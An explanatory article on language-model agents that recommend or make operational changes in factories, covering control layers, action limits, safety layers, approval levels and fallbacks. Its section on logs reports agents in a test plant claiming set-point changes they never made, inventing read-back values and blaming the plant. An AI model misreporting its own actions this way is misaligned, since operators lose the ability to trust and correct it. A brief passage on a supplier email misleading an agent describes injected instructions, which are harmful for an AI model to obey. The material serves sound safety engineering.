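# Factory decision-support agents that act on their own recommendations

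## Factory decisions and the software that supports them

A decision-support agent is software that combines data about a plant and its supply chain, chooses a course of action, and either recommends it to a person or carries it out. In a factory, the action is an operational change, meaning any change to how the plant runs, such as a new target speed or temperature for a machine, a revised production schedule, a maintenance order, an order for materials, or a different route for a product through the plant. Operators, planners and buyers have long used computers for these decisions, usually with a separate system for each kind of decision. An agent reads several of those systems together and, where the company allows it, also writes to them.

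A hypothetical plant makes plastic pipe. Its extruder, a heated barrel with a rotating screw inside, melts resin pellets, and a pump pushes the melt through a ring-shaped die. On a Tuesday morning, the pump's vibration is rising, a resin delivery is two days late, and a large order is due on Friday.

An agent with access to all of this could open a maintenance order for the pump, resequence production, buy resin from a second supplier, or lower the extruder speed. Each choice affects the others. Repairing the pump stops the line for some hours in a week with little spare time. Slowing the extruder reduces the load on the pump and makes the remaining resin last longer, but the line makes less pipe before Friday. Buying resin from a second supplier keeps the line supplied but doesn't fix the pump. Resequencing helps only if the plant has other jobs that use a resin it already holds. Ordinarily,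 a maintenance planner, a scheduler, a buyer and the operator on shift would make these decisions, each looking at a different screen.

### The layers of factory software

The lowest level is the control loop, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes in a 2023 security guide for operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the target value supplied by an operator or another program, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, applies the correction. If the set point for the extruder screw is 60 revolutions a minute and the sensor reads 58, the controller speeds up the motor until the reading reaches 60. Lowering the extruder speed therefore only requires changing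 the set point, and the controller then adjusts the motor to match.

Loops can also be nested, so that one loop supplies the set point of another. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for such loops, and notes that people may not reliably meet the timing requirements. People make decisions at a higher level, where a person or a system chooses the set points, and do not approve each valve movement.

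Many refineries and chemical plants run two further programs above the basic controllers. Galan, De Prada and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time reconciled simulation as decision support tool for process operation*, explain both in a study of a Spanish refinery's hydrogen network. The lower one is model predictive control. It uses a model of how the process responds over time to work out which moves now will bring the plant closest to its targets later. In a simple version, the program chooses a series of adjustments that minimises

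$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(y_k-r)^2+\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(\Delta u_k)^2$$

where $y_k$ is the predicted value of, say, the melt temperature $k$ steps ahead, $r$ is its target, $\Delta u_k$ is the change made to a heater's set point at each step, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily abrupt changes count against a plan. The program must also keep every quantity within its limits. It applies only the first adjustment, measures again and solves the whole problem afresh. Looking ahead matters because a thick steel barrel takes minutes to warm up, and a controller that waited for the temperature to arrive before easing off would overshoot.

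The upper program, real-time optimisation, picks the targets themselves. Galan and colleagues write its task as

$$\min_u J(x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x,u)=0,\quad g(x,u)\le 0$$

Here $J$ is an economic cost, $u$ is the set of quantities the optimiser may choose, $x$ is the other process variables, $h$ is the plant model and $g$ is the limits on equipment and operation. The optimiser sends its solution to the model predictive controller as targets, and that controller sends set points to the basic controllers. Galan and colleagues put the optimiser's time scale at hours and the predictive controller's at minutes. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a similar hierarchy, with economic decisions every few hours or days and a bottom layer that acts within seconds.

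The systems that organise work sit above process control. They are usually classified using ISA-95, a standard of the International Society of Automation for connecting control systems to business systems. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* describes Level 0 as the physical process, Level 1 as the sensors and actuators, Level 2 as the automatic controllers, and Level 3 as manufacturing operations. According to OPC Foundation's *Why ISA-95?*, a plant typically runs a manufacturing execution system at Level 3 to manage production, and separate systems for laboratory tests, warehouse stock and maintenance. Level 4 is business planning, and its main software is enterprise resource planning (ERP). According to the trade magazine Control Global, ERP establishes the basic production schedule, material use, shipping and inventory levels. Supplier data comes from outside the company, as order confirmations,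 delivery notices or plain email.

| Layer | Time scale | What it settles in the pipe plant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, actuators and basic controllers (Levels 1 and 2) | Milliseconds to seconds | Holding the screw at its set speed |
| Model predictive control | Minutes | Adjusting heaters and screw speed together |
| Real-time optimisation | Hours | The most profitable speed and temperatures |
| Manufacturing operations (Level 3) | Seconds to days | The order of jobs; when to repair the pump |
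| Business planning (Level 4) | Days to months | How much resin to buy, and what to promise customers |
| Supplier data | Whenever the supplier sends it | When the late resin will arrive |

These layers also differ in what counts as up to date. The OPC Foundation explains that "real-time" means a few seconds after an event on the shop floor for Level 3 systems, but can mean daily, or within a few hours of the end of a shift, for Level 4. An agent in the pipe plant would compare a vibration reading from a moment ago with a stock figure from the previous evening. If it treated both as current, it could schedule a job that needs resin the night shift had already used.

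The optimisers leave much undecided. Galan and colleagues point out that the optimisers' models usually assume a steady state, which complex plants may rarely hold for long, and that the optimiser and the predictive controller often use inconsistent models that different departments maintain. Operators and technical staff still use experience to settle questions that involve people, safety, equipment availability or temporary disturbances. Tuesday's problem in the pipe plant is one of these, because no single layer covers the pump, the resin and the order.

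### Advisory, shadow and closed-loop mode

An agent can run in three modes, according to what happens to its output. In advisory mode the agent recommends and a person enters the change. In shadow mode it produces decisions that the plant records and compares with what people did, but never applies. In closed-loop mode the agent's output goes into the plant or business system without a person entering it. (Control engineers also use "closed loop" for any feedback loop, including the humble speed controller on the extruder. The two senses are easy to confuse.)

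The choice between advice and direct control is nearly as old as the industrial computer. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (Freilich, 1959) described computers that took live measurements from a process and calculated "operating guides", such as yields and heat balances, which the operator used to reset the controllers. In a 1956 trial, engineers from DuPont and the computer maker Burroughs sent about ten measurements from a chemical process at Niagara Falls down a telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia. Freilich saw a practical merit in keeping the operator between the computer and the controllers, because if the computer failed, the plant would be no worse off than it had been without one. He contrasted this with "automatic optimization", in which the computer moved the set points itself and the operator dealt with unusual situations.

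A forerunner of shadow mode appeared in the same year. *How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959) advised companies to collect a week to a month of operating records, calculate how a computer would have run the process over that period, and compare the calculated yields with the actual ones. Phister worked for a firm that sold control computers and offered the study to its customers free, so he had a commercial interest in the results. In both his method and live shadow running, the plant never carries out the computer's decisions, so their effect on yield remains a model's estimate. Shadow running can show where an agent and the operators disagree, but other evidence is needed to determine which of them was right.

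A reader's letter published by ISA dates the first closed-loop system in the petroleum and chemical industry to 15 March 1959, at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* reports that the installation raised operating efficiency and lowered catalyst costs, but gives no figures. In the museum's *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), an engineer recalls his first visit to a paper-mill control room run by an IBM 1800, a process-control computer of the 1960s. He was "a bit spooked" to see the knobs on the control panel turning by themselves as the computer changed the set points.

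By the 1990s the method followed a recognisable routine. *Real-time optimization boosts capacity of Korean olefins plant* (Yoon, Dasgupta and Mijares, 1996) describes how Hyundai Petrochemical and its contractor M.W. Kellogg introduced an optimiser at an ethylene plant in Daesan. The engineers first ran it disconnected from the controls to check whether its targets were valid and whether the operators would accept them. Then they moved the plant gradually towards those targets, refitting the model as conditions changed. They switched to closed-loop mode only when confidence was high, in November 1994, more than four years after the contract was awarded.

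From then on the optimiser generally completed a cycle every four hours. Its proposed set points appeared on the operators' consoles and took effect 15 minutes later unless an operator rejected them. This still counts as closed-loop mode because nobody had to enter or accept anything, and an operator who was busy with something else during that time had in effect agreed. Yoon worked for the plant's owner and his co-authors for the contractor. Their article reports a gain of about 12%, which it calls profit in one place and revenue in another.

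Software that changes a plant's set points without asking for approval is now commonly bought, and it is familiar in refining and chemicals. Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants* lists closed-loop optimisers from AspenTech, Aveva, Honeywell and Yokogawa as commercial successes.

### Agents and ordinary automation

Ordinary automation executes a decision that engineers made in advance. Suppose the pipe plant has a rule that stops the pump when vibration passes a fixed limit. Engineers chose the sensor, the limit and the response, and the controller only detects when vibration passes the limit. Phister wrote in 1959 that no computer could do more than its stored commands had instructed it to do.

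An optimiser has more latitude. The one at Daesan solved a model of 64,000 equations to find values for about 30 quantities. Engineers had not specified those values beforehand, but they had fixed which quantities it could change, how far each could move in one step, and what it should maximise. Because it took into account product prices and feedstock costs as well as plant measurements, it fits the definition of a decision-support agent, though a narrow one. It could change the feed to a furnace, but its model could not represent ordering more feedstock or postponing a repair.

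A language-model agent is a decision-support agent in which a large language model makes the choices and calls other software. Unlike an optimiser, it can use material that people wrote for other people, and it can choose between different kinds of action rather than only between values of the same few variables. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists sensor readings, alarm logs, maintenance records, technical documents and supplier information among these agents' inputs, and schedule changes, procurement, maintenance planning and process adjustments among their tasks.

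In the pipe plant, such an agent might begin with the vibration trend and search the maintenance log, where a technician noted in spring that the pump's bearing was noisy. It could look up the acceptable vibration in the manufacturer's manual. It could learn from the supplier's email that the truck will now arrive on Wednesday afternoon, and check the ERP system for how much resin Friday's order needs. It could then call a scheduling program to test whether the order would still ship on time if the line stopped for a repair on Wednesday morning. Engineers gave the agent access to these systems and some instructions about priorities, but none of them wrote a rule for a noisy bearing and a late truck in the same week. Phister's remark is still literally true, since the model runs on stored instructions, but nobody can tell by reading those instructions what the agent will do.

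That is also the main engineering objection. Ren and colleagues warn that the models' outputs are partly random and that an unverified error can damage equipment or interrupt production. A language model may give different recommendations on the same facts, whereas a vibration limit triggers the same response every time a reading crosses it, and a test can confirm this. Their proposed architecture therefore leaves calculation to specialised models and sends any command to physical equipment through the existing control system. For example, the language model would suggest considering a slower extruder speed, an optimiser could calculate that speed, and the existing basic controller would maintain it.

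Ren and colleagues also rank agents on five capability levels, from assistants that retrieve documents on request to agents that revise their own strategies from experience. The pipe plant's problem belongs on the fourth level, where an agent coordinates equipment, schedules and supply across several processes. The scale combines breadth of task with independence, but a company can set these separately. An agent able to weigh the pump against the resin can run in advisory mode for years, while the far narrower optimiser at Daesan ran in closed loop. For now, broad agents work mostly in or near advisory mode. Ren and colleagues say industrial use is at an early stage and often depends on predefined workflows, and a 2026 article by the trade publisher TechTarget describes agents that mainly coordinate work around the machines.

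The mode need not be the same for every action, because some are harder to undo than others. Lowering the extruder speed means changing one number in the control system, and an operator can restore the old number within seconds, although pipe already made at the wrong thickness stays that way. A maintenance order sends a technician to work on the pump. A purchase order goes to another company, which may have loaded the resin onto a truck before anyone at the plant decides to cancel.

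## How a recommendation becomes a change in the plant

A recommendation has no effect until some system accepts a write, such as a new value in a controller or a new order in the ERP system. Before the write, software has to collect and timestamp the measurements, work out what is wrong, choose an action, test it, and check that the agent is allowed to take it. Afterwards, it has to confirm that the plant actually changed, and the plant needs a way to reverse the change if it was a mistake.

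Invented figures for the pipe plant illustrate these steps. It is noon on Tuesday. The extruder turns at 60 revolutions a minute and makes 500 kg of pipe an hour, and output is proportional to speed. The large order needs another 31 tonnes by noon on Friday. Running without a break for those 72 hours would make 36 tonnes. The maintenance planner could repair the pump in six hours, starting at 8 am on Wednesday. The agent is considering two actions: slowing the extruder to 54 revolutions a minute until the repair, to reduce strain on the pump, and buying resin from the second supplier in case the late truck is delayed again.

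### From measurements to a proposal

The agent first has to align its data in time. The last stock count, at 10 pm on Monday, showed 21 tonnes of resin. The line has used 500 kg an hour for the 14 hours since then, so the remaining 14 tonnes will last until 4 pm on Wednesday. If the agent treated the old count as current, it would calculate that the resin would last until Thursday morning and would see no risk in a truck due on Wednesday afternoon. Material also takes time to move through the machine. The pipe leaving the die now entered the barrel as pellets some minutes ago, so the agent must compare the pipe's thickness with the barrel temperatures from that time.

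A freshness check sets a maximum age for each measurement and blocks any proposal that depends on an older one. A plausibility check looks for recent values that are probably false because they lie outside the possible range, never change, or disagree with related measurements. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a South Korean test plant for drying air where such checks would be useful. Several research groups use its commercial equipment daily. One dew-point transmitter reads high, so the operators ignore it. A range check alone would miss this error because the readings are within the possible range. A status flag can show normal operation while the drying unit is cycling abnormally, and a humidity reading held at 0% once triggered a series of shutdowns. In the pipe plant, a loose vibration sensor could look like a failing bearing, so the agent should check whether the bearing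 is also getting hotter.

Diagnosis depends heavily on what the agent knows about the plant. Joo and Kim gave language-model agents records of past situations and scored whether they avoided the most tempting misreading of each. Giving the measurements names and units, instead of raw controller addresses, raised the avoidance rate by about 55 percentage points, more than any other information did. The operators' journal helped much less when the agents had to search it. They called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, although they used the journal's lessons when the researchers put them in the prompt. So the technician's note from spring about the noisy pump bearing may not help unless someone copies it from the maintenance log into the text that the agent always receives.

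The agent then chooses an action. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of reducing throughput rather than demanding more cooling, and treats this as the kind of high-level judgement that suits a language model. Slowing the extruder to protect its pump is a similar choice. Along with the new speed, a proposal should give the later steps an expected result and an end time, as in "Run at 54 revolutions until the repair starts, then return to 60; vibration should fall within ten minutes."

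### Testing the proposal

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built a full version of the testing step for two simulated processes, a set of mixing tanks and a chemical reactor. Given a fault, a planning agent chooses a state for the process to move to. An action agent turns that choice into commands for valves and pumps, or into new set points. A simulation of the faulty plant then runs the commands, and fixed rules check the result for limit violations, excessive recovery time, overshoot, and commands that move equipment too fast. The rules also check the interlocks, which block an action unless some condition holds, such as a valve being open before a pump starts.

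If the proposal fails a check, the software puts the reason into the next prompt and the agents try again. If they find no acceptable plan in the time allowed, a fail-safe strategy takes over. Vyas and colleagues use language models mainly for planning and choosing actions, and leave approval to ordinary code. This is sensible because a model that has just justified a bad plan may well accept the same justification when it checks the plan.

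The right test depends on the kind of change. The *Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control* prescribes a symbolic check for a change of operating mode, such as switching from filling a tank to emptying it. In this check, software looks up whether the plant's rules allow the switch. The tutorial prescribes a simulation for a new set point, because the result depends on how the process responds over time. Many faults need both a mode change and a new set point, in that order.

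A harmful change can still pass simulation if the diagnosis is wrong. Vyas and colleagues assume that the monitoring software has already identified the fault, and the simulation takes that fault as an input. Suppose the pipe plant's agent attributes the vibration to a worn bearing when the cause is a loose mounting. The simulation would show vibration falling at the lower speed. In the real plant, 54 revolutions might be closer to the pump frame's resonant speed, which would make the vibration worse.

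### Authority, action limits and the write

In the Korean plant, an agent can change a set point only through one piece of code, which Joo and Kim call a safety layer. This layer checks whether the set point is on the list allowed for that run, whether the value is within the permitted range, and whether a person has recently written a value to the plant. It then checks the size of the step, the total change in the past hour, the cumulative change, and the time since the last change. If the command passes every check, the layer writes the value, reads it back, and records the command. It also records refused commands.

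For the extruder, a simple set of action limits could be

$$45\le v\le 65,\qquad |v-v_{\text{now}}|\le 3,\qquad |v-v_{\text{operator}}|\le 6$$

where $v$ is the requested speed in revolutions a minute, $v_{\text{now}}$ is the present set point and $v_{\text{operator}}$ is the last value that a person chose. A waiting time of ten minutes between changes completes the set. The agent can't go from 60 to 54 in one move under these limits. It must request 57, wait, and then request 54.

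Each limit stops a different mistake. The range blocks a slipped decimal point that turns 54 into 540. The step limit prevents a sudden jump in barrel pressure. The limit on total change stops a slow drift, in which many small, reasonable-looking adjustments take the machine far from its intended settings. The waiting time keeps the agent from changing the speed again before the first change has had its effect. The check for recent human changes keeps the agent from undoing a correction an operator has just made.

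In 14 live runs, Joo and Kim's safety layer received 61 commands and refused 25. Of the refused commands, 15 named a set point that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. The researchers told the agents the goal but not the limits, which the agents had to discover by being refused. Agents told the limits in advance might overstep less often. One agent kept requesting further changes after reaching the cumulative limit, and the run stopped after five refusals in a row. The runs did not really test the check for recent human changes, because nobody else wrote to the plant during them.

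Limits also restrict useful changes. In one task the agent had to warm a chamber by 0.6 °C, but the cumulative limit on its adjustments allowed only about 0.5 °C of warming. The resulting temperature was still inside the target band, but engineers who set such a limit must decide how much performance to give up for it.

Separate credentials determine which systems the agent can write to. In the pipe plant, the account that reads vibration data should be read-only. The account for set points should be able to change only the extruder speed, and the purchasing account should create orders only up to a fixed value. If text in a supplier's email misled the agent into trying to change a barrel temperature, the attempt would fail because none of its accounts has permission. With a single all-purpose account, one error or stolen password would expose every system the agent can write to.

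### Confirmation, logs and rollback

Reading the set point back shows that the controller received the number, but not that the process responded. In Joo and Kim's live runs, the dew point reached its target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. The chamber temperature took about an hour in the four runs where it reached its target band. The pipe plant's agent should read back 54 within seconds and then, ten minutes later, compare the vibration with its prediction. If the vibration hasn't fallen, the diagnosis was probably wrong, and there is little reason to leave the line running slowly.

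The agent's own change may also make the process look abnormal for a while. Vyas and colleagues have the monitoring software ignore the expected disturbance after an approved action, unless the process crosses a hard safety limit. Without such a rule, an agent could mistake the effects of its last correction for a new fault and correct them too.

The agent's own report is poor evidence that a change was made. In at least 4 of the 14 live runs, Joo and Kim's agents reported set-point changes they had never made. In one of them, the agent issued no command for three hours and ten minutes but reported five changes, and for four of these it gave values it claimed to have read back. When it found that the set point had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. The researchers could tell what had happened because the safety layer kept its own log. A plant's log should likewise come from the software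 that performs the writes, and should record the old value, the new value, the time, the data behind the decision and the account used.

Rollback means returning the plant or business system to its state before the change. For a set point, the software stores the old value and writes it back, as Joo and Kim's software did at the end of every run. The process itself takes longer to return. Their chamber responds to a temperature change with a time constant of about three hours, meaning that it covers roughly 63% of the way to its new temperature in that time. Rollback also cannot recover the production that the pipe plant lost at 54 revolutions.

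A plant also needs a plan for an agent that stops working halfway through. One common method is a heartbeat, a signal that the agent's computer sends every few seconds. If the signal stops, the basic controller ignores the agent and returns to the previous controller or to the operator's last value, usually gradually so that the machine doesn't jump. Holding the agent's last value would be simpler and is often safe for a while, but it could leave a temporary slowdown in place all week, which is why the proposal needed an end time.

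*ThermoLLM* (2026), a study of simulated building heating and cooling, uses a stricter fallback than the retries in the mixing plant. Every 15 minutes, a language model plans set points for the next 75 minutes, and the software applies only the first 15 minutes of the plan. If the response is invalid or the connection fails, the software immediately uses set points from fixed rules and doesn't query the model again until the next interval. It also records whether each action came from the model or the rules. Without this record, a company could credit its agent with results that the fallback produced.

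### The safety instrumented system

The safeguards described so far protect production as well as people, and most of them run on the same computers and networks as ordinary control. A safety instrumented system is separate, with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. When a measurement crosses a fixed limit, the system brings the process to a safe state, whatever the other controls are doing.

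If hardened plastic blocks the extruder's die while the screw and the pump keep turning, the pressure can rise until a fitting bursts and molten plastic escapes. A safety function against this could use three pressure sensors, a logic unit that acts when any two read above the limit, and switches that cut power to both motors. Because a stop requires two high readings, one faulty sensor can't stop the line by reading too high or prevent a necessary stop by reading too low. Engineers normally design the switches to open when they lose power, so a cut cable also stops the machine.

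This protection works against a faulty agent because the agent has no account on the safety system and its chosen speed is not an input to the decision to stop. The sensors also have to be separate. If the controller and the safety system shared one pressure sensor, a fault in it could give both a wrong reading. The fail-safe strategy that Vyas and colleagues describe takes over when their agents run out of time, whereas a safety instrumented system monitors continuously and needs no handover.

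The plant's safety system covers only the hazards that engineers identified when they designed it, and its only response is usually to stop the process. It will not react to pipe with a thin wall or to 20 tonnes of the wrong resin. An agent can also weaken this protection without changing the safety system, by making dangerous situations more frequent. Suppose the system fails once in every hundred times the plant needs it. If pressure reaches the limit once in ten years, the plant can expect a failure about once in a thousand years. If an agent's adjustments bring the pressure to the limit every year, the plant can expect a failure about once in a hundred years.

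### Four write paths

The same agent may write to the control system, the schedule, the maintenance system and the purchasing system, and an error unfolds differently in each.

| Write path | Time until it has an effect | How far the plant can undo it | Who would probably notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | Seconds in the controller, minutes to hours in the process | The number at once; lost or faulty product never | The operator on shift, or quality control later |
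| Schedule | At the next job change, often within hours | Easily until workers start setting up the next job | The shift supervisor, or the crew preparing the machine |
| Maintenance order | Hours to days, when a technician starts | Easily until the technician opens the machine | The maintenance planner or the technician |
| Purchase order | Minutes to reach the supplier, days to deliver | Only if the supplier agrees, possibly for a fee | The buyer, the supplier, or the warehouse on delivery |

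Set-point changes are the easiest to reverse, but they pass through the fewest people before taking effect. The slower paths include unplanned checks. A technician who arrives to repair the wrong pump will probably say so, and a supplier may call about an order ten times the usual size. Companies lose these checks as they automate the steps in between, for example when the supplier's software accepts the order.

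The resin purchase shows the difference. The agent has to test it together with the rest of the plan, using the corrected stock of 14 tonnes and the supplier's latest delivery time. At 54 revolutions, the line uses 450 kg an hour, or 9 tonnes by 8 am on Wednesday, and then nothing during the six-hour repair. The remaining 5 tonnes last another ten hours at full speed, until midnight. If the truck comes on Wednesday afternoon as promised, the plant doesn't need the second supplier. The purchase is insurance against a further delay of many hours, and its price has to be weighed against the cost of missing the order.

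If the agent decides to buy, the purchasing software checks that the supplier is approved, that the amount is within the agent's spending limit, and that no similar order is already open. Action limits for purchases would cap both the value of each order and the weekly total, since an agent could otherwise split a large order into several small ones. A reply from the ERP system confirms only that it stored the order, so the agent must wait for the supplier to confirm the grade, quantity and date. Once the supplier has confirmed, cancelling needs its agreement, so the plant might let the agent draft an order but make releasing it a separate action with its own credentials.

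### Requests from outside the control system

Many agents will run outside the core control system, on a company server or in a supplier's cloud. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has published the NAMUR Open Architecture for this purpose. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) explains that the architecture leaves the existing control hierarchy intact and adds a second channel beside it. One zone contains the core process control. A second, which the plant owner also controls, holds monitoring and optimisation software for that plant, and a third holds central software for the whole company. At first, data could only flow outwards, so an outside program could read a valve's position but not move the valve.

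A further recommendation, NE 178, provides a way back in. It calls the process "verification of request", because the outside program never writes to the controls and can only ask for a change. Pakala and Diedrich demonstrated the steps on a water tank, where an outside program asks the plant to shut off the water supply:

1. In authentication and authorisation, a server establishes who is asking and whether that program may make requests. A program that fails to authenticate gets no reply.
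2. In verification, the server tests the request against true-or-false rules written by the plant owner, for example on which program may ask for which change.
3. In mapping, software on the plant's side translates "close the valve that regulates the inflow" into a change to one variable of one valve. The outside program doesn't need to know how the plant is wired.
4. In acceptance, the software checks whether the plant is in a suitable state and whether any staff needed for the change are on site.
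5. In mapping verification, it checks whether this exact change is needed and possible now. If a request contains several changes and one of them is impossible, it rejects them all.

The tank's owner allows the supply valve to close only while the tank's level is above the midpoint of its permitted range. If the level is lower, the last step fails and the valve stays open, even though the requester is genuine and the request type is permitted. An ordinary range limit couldn't block this request, because "closed" is always a valid valve position.

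Pakala and Diedrich worked from a published account of the draft, but Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists the same five steps for the final recommendation. At the end of the process, Pakala and Diedrich's prototype assumes that the valve carried out the software's command and reports the request as implemented. A real installation would need to measure the flow to confirm the change.

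The recommendation also keeps the plant's internal design confidential. According to Valve World Expo, the requester receives the status of its request but no internal information about the system. This protects the owner's know-how, but it conflicts with the method of Vyas and colleagues, whose agents revise a rejected plan based on exactly which check it failed. An agent told only that its request was refused may send a series of guesses, as the agents in the Korean plant did when searching for the permitted set point.

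NE 178 says plants should automate the acceptance step where they can. Verification of request therefore doesn't by itself require an approval gate, where a named person must accept the change, and there is disagreement about whether it should.

### NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint

In November 2026, the chip company NVIDIA described in detail a design in which several agents share this work (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA calls it a reference architecture, which means a pattern for developers to adapt rather than a finished product. A "factory manager agent" based on a language model interprets a task, divides it among specialist agents, and keeps a memory of the work.

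The main example is a line that solders components onto circuit boards. According to the page's summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, an automatic camera inspection first flags a board. A visual inspection agent examines the board again, and a fleet management agent, demonstrated in a robot simulator, sends a robot to carry it to the rework station. A root-cause agent then analyses measurements from the line and reports its evidence and a recommended corrective action.

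The sequence ends there, so people have to decide on the correction, change the soldering process, and check whether the defects stop. NVIDIA leaves developers at each company to connect the data and tools beforehand and to define which decisions require an operator's review. The blueprint therefore allows for an approval gate, but two factories could follow it and give their agents very different authority.

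The first adopters differ in whether their systems advise people or act on their own. In its June 2026 announcement, NVIDIA reported that Foxconn's system gives managers and operators answers and action plans, while Advantech's autonomously manages the energy used for heating, ventilation and lighting in its own factories. Advantech projects an energy saving of 10%.

Some safeguards lie outside the agents. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* describes running an agent in a sandbox, a closed software environment, while a gateway handles its credentials and network access. An agent that misunderstands its instructions therefore can't grant itself access to another system. But it could still send a bad value to a system it is allowed to use, so a plant with this design still needs action limits in its control system.

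### Where action limits fail

An action limit compares a requested value with fixed numbers, so a change can be within the limit and still be wrong for the situation. Suppose the pipe plant's haul-off, the machine that pulls the finished pipe away from the die, normally slows in step with the extruder. On Tuesday morning a technician switched the haul-off to manual control while looking into a quality problem. When the agent lowers the extruder speed by 10%, the haul-off keeps pulling at its old speed, and a pipe wall that should be 4.0 mm thick comes out at about 3.6 mm, even though the speed, the steps and the waiting time were all within their limits. The resin order could go wrong in the same way if the supplier is approved and the price is acceptable but the customer's contract permits only the original resin.

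A rule that checks the mode of the haul-off would prevent the first mistake, just as the water-level rule protects the tank, but someone must think of the rule in advance. Vyas and colleagues found a related failure in their simulated tanks. When a sensor was faulty, one of the two models they tested sometimes sent the liquid through a bypass even though the normal route still worked. The action agent then carried out the wrong plan without error.

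Changes can also be harmless one at a time and harmful together. If $s$ is the fraction by which the agent slows the line until Friday and $r$ is the length of the repair in hours, the plant will make

$$Q=500\,(1-s)\,(72-r)\ \text{kg}$$

and it needs 31,000 kg. Slowing the line by 10% with no repair gives 32,400 kg. A six-hour repair at full speed gives 33,000 kg. Both are enough. Together they give 29,700 kg, and the order is 1.3 tonnes short. If the agent restores full speed after the repair, as it proposed to, the plant makes 32,000 kg and meets the order. A forgotten end time is enough to make two acceptable changes into a late delivery.

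Separate limits on $s$ and $r$ allow both to be large at once, but the order cannot be met when they are. Engineers could tighten the limits to exclude those combinations, but this would also forbid many changes that are harmless alone. It is better to test the whole plan, including every change already under way, and to test it again whenever one of those changes is altered.

Separate limits can also split up changes that belong together. In the Korean plant, 11 of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water set point, which the plant's own guidance advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. Joo and Kim's agents were right to connect the two, but the run allowed changes to only one set point, so the safety layer correctly refused the chilled-water commands under its rules.

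The problem grows when several agents act. Ren and colleagues warn that agents for scheduling, quality and supply may have different data and objectives and make conflicting decisions. NAMUR's rule of rejecting a whole request if one part is impossible helps only when the changes arrive in the same request. In the pipe plant, the slower speed is in the control system and the repair is in the maintenance system, and two agents may have entered them an hour apart. Neither system can calculate Friday's output by itself, so the plant has to build a check that reads both.

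## Arguments over when a person must approve

The technical checks work whether or not a person must approve a change, so each plant owner still has to decide which changes need approval. Engineers and psychologists have argued about this choice since the 1970s, but mostly for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and not all of their arguments apply to a factory. For example, a pilot whose engine fails during take-off has a second or two to decide, while the buyer in the pipe plant can take an hour over the resin order.

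### Levels and stages of automation

Much of the vocabulary comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles that introduced a scale of ten levels. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) reprints a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. The right-hand column below applies this version to the slower extruder speed.

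| Level | What the computer does | In the pipe plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator notices the vibration and picks a speed |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A screen lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The agent suggests 54 and the operator types it in |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | The operator presses "accept" and the software writes 54 |
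| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The software writes 54 after 15 minutes unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The software writes 54 and a message appears on the console |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only on request | The operator finds the change by opening the log |
| 9 | Acts, and itself decides whether to inform anyone | The agent reports the change if it rates it as important |
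| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | The operator has no say |

At level 5 a person must approve each change, at level 6 the software acts unless someone vetoes the change within a set period, and at level 7 it acts and gives notice. The optimiser at Daesan, with its 15-minute wait, ran at level 6. Inagaki considers the distinction between levels 5 and 6 the most important, because a person keeps the final authority only up to level 5. If nobody answers, the extruder stays at 60 under level 5 but slows down under level 6. Closed-loop mode can also include an approval step, since the software still enters the change once a person has accepted it.

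Under supervision by exception, the agent handles routine cases alone, at level 7 or 8 on the scale, and refers unusual ones to a person, at level 4 or 5. If fixed rules outside the agent determine which cases are unusual, the operator can read the rules and know which cases will never be referred to them. If the agent decides, the arrangement is closer to level 9.

A single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole agent. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each stage can have its own level. For the extruder, the stages are reading the vibration, diagnosing a worn bearing, choosing 54 revolutions and writing the set point. A company could automate the first two almost completely and still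 have a person make the choice.

An approval gate sits between the third stage and the fourth, so the reviewer relies largely on the first two stages for information about the plant. Designers sometimes withhold information at these stages on purpose. In Inagaki's example, if an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft's systems may keep the fire bell silent until the plane has climbed to about 400 feet. An agent's summary can also omit something by accident. If it leaves out that the haul-off is on manual control, an operator who relies on it will approve the slower speed and the plant will make thin pipe.

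### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known warning about human supervision is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Operators need skill to take over control, and that skill fades without use. Experienced process operators can move a plant to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have lost this ability. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually gone wrong.

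The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who has to step in at once cannot prepare this way. She also worried that later generations of supervisors would never gain the experience of running the plant by hand, which the first supervisors of an automated plant still drew on.

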